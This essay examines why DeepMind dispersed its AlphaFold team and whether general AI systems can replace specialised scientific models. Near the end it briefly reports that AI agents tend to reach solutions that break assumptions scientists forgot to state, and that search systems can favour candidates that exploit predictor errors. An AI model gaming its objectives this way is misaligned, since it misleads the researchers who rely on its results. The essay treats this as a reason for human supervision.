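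Jumper was one of those who left. Earlier in 2026, he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, had joined Code Strike, an internal group that Google assembled because its models were behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's at writing software. In June, Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and both companies confirmed it, as The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who also worked on AlphaFold, are joining him.

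Kohli told the Financial Times that DeepMind had spent nine years on grand challenges and that "the strategy has evolved". The Decoder concludes that DeepMind is abandoning its old approach, but both it and PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* say that DeepMind is now also building Gemini-powered systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. That sounds more like an addition to the old approach. The people who moved to fusion or genomics are presumably still working on specific scientific problems.

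DeepMind confirmed the moves but played down their significance. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many had happened more than a year earlier, and the public database and prediction server are still running. The company also said many of AlphaFold's researchers still work at Google, DeepMind or Isomorphic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*.

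Losing nearly a quarter of the authors would be much more serious if most had left in the past year than if they had left steadily since the AlphaFold 2 paper came out in July 2021. If a quarter of a group leaves over five years, the annual loss is 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 5.6 per cent, which would be unremarkable for a technology company. The departure of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel probably matters more than the total, since a colleague told the Financial Times that all three were core members of the company.

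A week after the story appeared, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair, according to memos quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). He remains chief executive of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had helped manage the AlphaFold 2 project, now runs DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

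AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying the change would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, including his work at Isomorphic. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denies this. Either way, Hassabis, who protected AlphaFold inside DeepMind, no longer controls the laboratory's staff and budget.

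### Why DeepMind did it

The break-up has at least three possible explanations. The team may have finished its task, competition over language models may have crowded out narrow science, or general systems may have become a better way to do science. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* calls the first the "kindest reading".

Moult and Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group did some of the research AlphaFold built on, think the task was finished. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Marks asked Scientific American. Moult wasn't surprised by the break-up either, because DeepMind had got the clear success it wanted.

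DeepMind's timeline supports them. If many of the moves took place before the summer of 2025, they came soon after the team had released AlphaFold 3 and its code, and before Google's troubles of 2026. But the team had finished only what it set out to do. Scientists still don't know how proteins switch between shapes, and Kohli says his own scientists are working on this. A protein that takes several shapes has no single right answer to compare with a prediction, so progress will be harder to demonstrate than a win at CASP. That might make the problem less attractive to a company that wants clear successes, though biologists need it solved just as much.

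There is also good evidence of competitive pressure. Google had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro when Nolan reported on the company in August, and three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding. One of them said that when something is going badly, Google's usual response is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Code Strike fits this description well. A Nobel laureate in chemistry would probably not be working on coding tools unless the company badly needed better ones, though Jumper may have wanted to go. He had said the year before that he expected very broad AI systems to transform science.

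Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the day Hassabis changed jobs. Dean is starting a company to speed up discovery in machine learning, science and engineering, and is taking with him Oriol Vinyals, who helped develop AlphaFold 2's network. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports Dean as saying that outside a public company he could make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". This suggests that he found Google constraining for science. But Google is a founding investor in his company, so it still has some interest in such research.

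The evidence that competition broke up the AlphaFold team in particular is weaker. Nolan's anonymous engineers were mainly explaining Gemini's delays. They also said that some colleagues were leaving for rivals that had not gone public, hoping that shares in those companies would make them rich. The same hope could have drawn people away from AlphaFold even if Google had done everything it could to keep the team together.

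Alphabet also kept investing in specialised biology. In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion from investors including Alphabet, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion that November, again with significant investment from Alphabet. The second sum is roughly a hundred times the crude estimate of £38 million for the AlphaFold team's first four years. So although competition may have left less room for open protein research inside DeepMind, Alphabet still supported protein research that it hopes to profit from.

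The rejoinder depends on the remaining explanation, that general systems have become the better way to do science. Kohli had argued for this view before the news broke. In his essay, he says that future systems will be "increasingly general" and contrasts them with specialist models for predicting proteins or the weather. However, a company that was only trying to catch up with its rivals could give the same reason for moving staff to Gemini.

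The three explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Evidence | Task finished | Competition | General systems are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people moved | Soon after AlphaFold 3, in 2024 and early 2025 | After Gemini fell behind | After Gemini-based systems had produced good science |
| Where they went | Other scientific problems | Coding and commercial products | Gemini-based tools for scientists |
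| Computing time for science | About the same | Less | About the same, but with more of it for general systems |
| Open problems about proteins | DeepMind leaves them to others | DeepMind drops them even if a team is making progress | General systems start to solve them |

DeepMind could largely settle why its researchers moved by publishing the dates of the moves and the share of its computing power that goes to science. The public evidence fits more than one explanation, and different people may well have moved for different reasons. The completion of the task probably explains why DeepMind no longer needed an AlphaFold team, while competition is the best explanation for Jumper and Adler's move to coding. Whether general systems had overtaken specialised ones has to be judged by their results.

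### Where general systems have taken over

At DeepMind, general systems have already replaced specialised ones in at least two areas, both of them in mathematics.

One is matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 grids of numbers takes 8 multiplications, but the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that takes 7. A 4×4 grid is a 2×2 grid of smaller 2×2 grids, so his method can be used at both levels, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. DeepMind first attacked problems of this kind with AlphaTensor, a specialised descendant of AlphaZero. It later used AlphaEvolve, a much more general system, to get the 4×4 case down to 48, as Kohli explains in the Sequoia Capital podcast *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*.

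In AlphaEvolve, Gemini writes many candidate programs, and a separate evaluator program runs and scores each one. The system keeps the best candidates, prompts Gemini to improve them, and repeats the process. FunSearch, an earlier version, could fill in only a small part of a program, and a researcher had to write the rest as a template. AlphaEvolve can change a whole program, in any of several programming languages. Engineers can also read the programs it produces, which Kohli says is why they prefer it to a neural network for jobs like scheduling work in a data centre, where they need to find the fault when something breaks.

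Kohli reports that DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. These are DeepMind's own figures, but outsiders can easily check this kind of result by counting the multiplications in a program themselves. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano later tested the system on further problems and found that it could help discover new results, but they worked with DeepMind's team, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent.

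The other area is competition mathematics, where the specialised AlphaProof and its companion program solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini solved five problems perfectly and reached gold-medal standard. According to Kohli, the Gemini version incorporates some of what DeepMind learned from AlphaProof. The general system therefore did better partly because it drew on research on the narrow one, and a laboratory that had skipped the narrow system might have taken longer to build the general one.

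In both areas, someone can check a proposed answer quickly and reliably. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that AlphaEvolve is suitable wherever researchers have an evaluator they trust, but in much of biology they don't have one. Suppose AlphaEvolve proposed 1,000 possible shapes for a protein that nobody had measured. To score them, researchers would have to measure the protein's structure, which would cost $120,000 by X-ray, according to an estimate Kahn cites. That one measurement would be enough to score all 1,000 shapes, but after making it, the researchers would no longer need the prediction.

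### Hypotheses and molecules

DeepMind's best-known general system for biology is AI co-scientist, which Google launched in 2025. It consists of several copies of Gemini with different instructions. One copy proposes hypotheses, and others criticise, rank and edit them. Kohli says its first answer may be little better than an ordinary Gemini model's, but the answers improve a great deal if the copies keep working for days. He tentatively suggests that this is because Gemini is better at recognising good ideas than at producing them, so it helps to generate many and discard most.

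Researchers at Imperial College London gave the system a question about antimicrobial resistance that they had already spent years answering. Hassabis writes that it analysed decades of literature and "independently arrived" at their hypothesis. This was a good test in some ways because laboratory experiments had already shown that the answer was right. But the researchers knew which question to ask, and choosing it may have been a large part of the achievement. To judge the system fairly, we would need to know how many other hypotheses it proposed and whether a scientist without the answer would have picked the right one.

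Kohli says that his team and its collaborators, including researchers at Stanford, also tested some of the system's hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs and new targets for treatment. He calls the results "promising", and they are more impressive than a chatbot's suggestions because the team checked them in a laboratory. But the company that built the system took part in the evaluation, and AI co-scientist has not had an independent test like the one CASP gave AlphaFold.

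DeepMind's specialists have meanwhile continued to build narrow systems. AlphaGenome predicts how changing a single letter of DNA will affect the many processes that switch genes on and off. This is difficult because the DNA that controls a gene can be far from the gene itself, but AlphaGenome can process very long sequences and still predict fine details. Like AlphaFold, it learns from data that biologists have already collected, and it isn't designed to choose research questions.

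The closest successor to AlphaFold comes from outside DeepMind. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, which predicts how a potential drug will sit in a protein, how strongly the two will bind, and where on the protein a drug could attach. Isomorphic says that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, a public test. That part contains the proteins and drugs least like any in the training data.

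Isomorphic also tested IsoDDE on antibodies, the proteins with which the immune system recognises invaders. Across 334 cases, IsoDDE made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an openly available rival. These ratios don't give the actual success rates, but since IsoDDE can't have succeeded in more than 100 per cent of cases, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in at most about 43 per cent and Boltz-2 in at most about 5 per cent.

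Isomorphic gave IsoDDE only the amino acid sequence of the protein cereblon. Scientists had known for 15 years of one main site where a drug could attach to it, until a group found a second by experiment. IsoDDE predicted both sites. As with AI co-scientist at Imperial, people had found the answer first, but IsoDDE's prediction is easier to assess because it specifies sites on a particular protein.

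The Pharma Letter points out that nobody has independently replicated IsoDDE's results. Outside scientists were impressed, according to Scientific American, but Isomorphic Labs has not released the program, and its 27-page report explains very little about how to build a similar one.

This secrecy weakens one of Moult's reassurances. He told Scientific American that he doubted the AlphaFold team's break-up would do much harm, because other people were now doing the work. So far they have usually caught up with DeepMind within a year or two, but DeepMind had told them a good deal about its methods. The developers of open programs now have much less to copy, and if Isomorphic's figures are right, the best of those programs is far behind on antibodies.

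IsoDDE is also evidence that general systems have not yet made specialised predictors obsolete. Isomorphic is an Alphabet company and would have every reason to use Gemini for this work if Gemini did it better, but it built a specialised system.

### A direct test on proteins

Only a direct comparison could show that a general model had displaced AlphaFold. CASP could make one by testing a general model under the same rules as other entrants. The organisers would have to block the model from using AlphaFold or any similar program, and from the AlphaFold database, which might already contain a prediction for a protein whose measured structure was still secret.

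Comparisons between AlphaFold and general models should cover confidence estimates as well as accuracy. AlphaFold gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure it predicts. These estimates are fairly well calibrated, so the parts with the highest confidence are usually right. Kohli told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that biologists use AlphaFold because of these estimates. A scientist who trusted a single wrong prediction might lose a year or two. He added that the language models of the time lacked calibrated confidence estimates. A general model that matched AlphaFold's average accuracy without reliable confidence estimates would be much less useful in a laboratory.

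Jumper succeeded in designing AlphaFold 2 around a small archive, which is a reason to expect a specialised program to do well in such a test. A general model was trained on far more text about proteins, including the papers on AlphaFold, but that does not mean it can do AlphaFold's calculations.

A general model might get round this by writing its own predictor. Researchers could set up AlphaEvolve, or a similar system, to write structure-prediction programs and score them on measured proteins it had not seen. The measured structures would provide the easy, reliable check that a single unmeasured protein lacks, although training each candidate program would take a lot of computing power. If this worked, the general system would have displaced the team that built AlphaFold, but biologists would still be using a narrow program.

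If a general system made narrow tools, it would be awkward for both sides. If those tools were better than the ones people make, advocates of tool-only development could no longer say that people don't need general systems to get narrow tools. Defenders of general AI would have to accept that society could use a tool, once it existed, without the system that made it.

### General models that call AlphaFold

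In his March 2026 essay, Hassabis writes that the next generation of AI systems will need to call on specialised tools, and that a model that needed a protein's structure "could use AlphaFold for that". He doesn't expect general models to do AlphaFold's job themselves.

Suppose a scientist wants to disable an enzyme that a parasite needs to survive. The general model reads the literature, picks a promising enzyme and sends its amino acid sequence to AlphaFold. AlphaFold returns a structure with a confidence estimate for each part. The model then looks for a place where a drug might attach. If the confidence estimate for that part is low, the model can suggest an experiment or try a different target. AlphaFold does what it would do for a person, and the general model takes over the decisions before and after the prediction.

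AlphaEvolve already has a similar division of labour, since Gemini proposes programs and a much simpler evaluator scores them. In biology, a specialised predictor could serve as the evaluator, scoring thousands of possible drugs suggested by a general model. But as Kohli told Sequoia Capital, researchers who don't fully trust a computer model have to check its predictions in the real world. A system that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find some that score well only because the predictor is wrong about them. The better the general model is at searching, the more accurate the predictor has to be, so progress on general systems could increase the demand for narrow ones.

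Isomorphic Labs seems to be building something like this. In a November 2026 press release about fundraising, the company says that it combines IsoDDE's specialised models with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems", but it doesn't say how much the agents contribute.

A hybrid system, in which a general model calls AlphaFold, is encouraging for advocates of tool-only development because a narrow model still predicts the structure. Millions of scientists already use AlphaFold directly. Without the general model, they would lose only what it adds by choosing which predictions to request and acting on the results.

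Kohli says that working out a target protein's structure and interactions sometimes took two years and now takes weeks or months. Hassabis puts the average time to develop a drug at ten years. On a rough calculation, even eliminating those two years would save only 20 per cent of the time. A general model could help with more of the process, such as deciding which protein to target and designing the molecule. But it couldn't do much to shorten the clinical trials, because doctors have to wait and see what happens to their patients. The case for the general model therefore depends on how much of the other eight years is spent on work it could speed up.

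Defenders of general AI can reply that many scientific questions don't involve such long waits, and that a general model could call tools from several fields on the same problem. A model that could use AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and a materials program might find a connection that no single specialist would. Hassabis has this kind of breakthrough in mind when he says that science needs general systems. He also thinks that using specialised tools will be critical for AGI itself. On his view, a laboratory that builds narrow tools is also making components for AGI, so these tools may not be the alternative to AGI that some people hoped for.

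However, the hybrid doesn't have to be autonomous. Aguirre's definition of Tool AI allows a closely supervised general assistant, so one that suggested which protein to examine, ran AlphaFold and then waited for a scientist's decision would probably qualify. It would stop qualifying if it ordered its own experiments and chose its own next question. Kohli gives a practical reason to keep a person involved. His collaborators find that agents tend to reach solutions that break assumptions the scientists forgot to write down.
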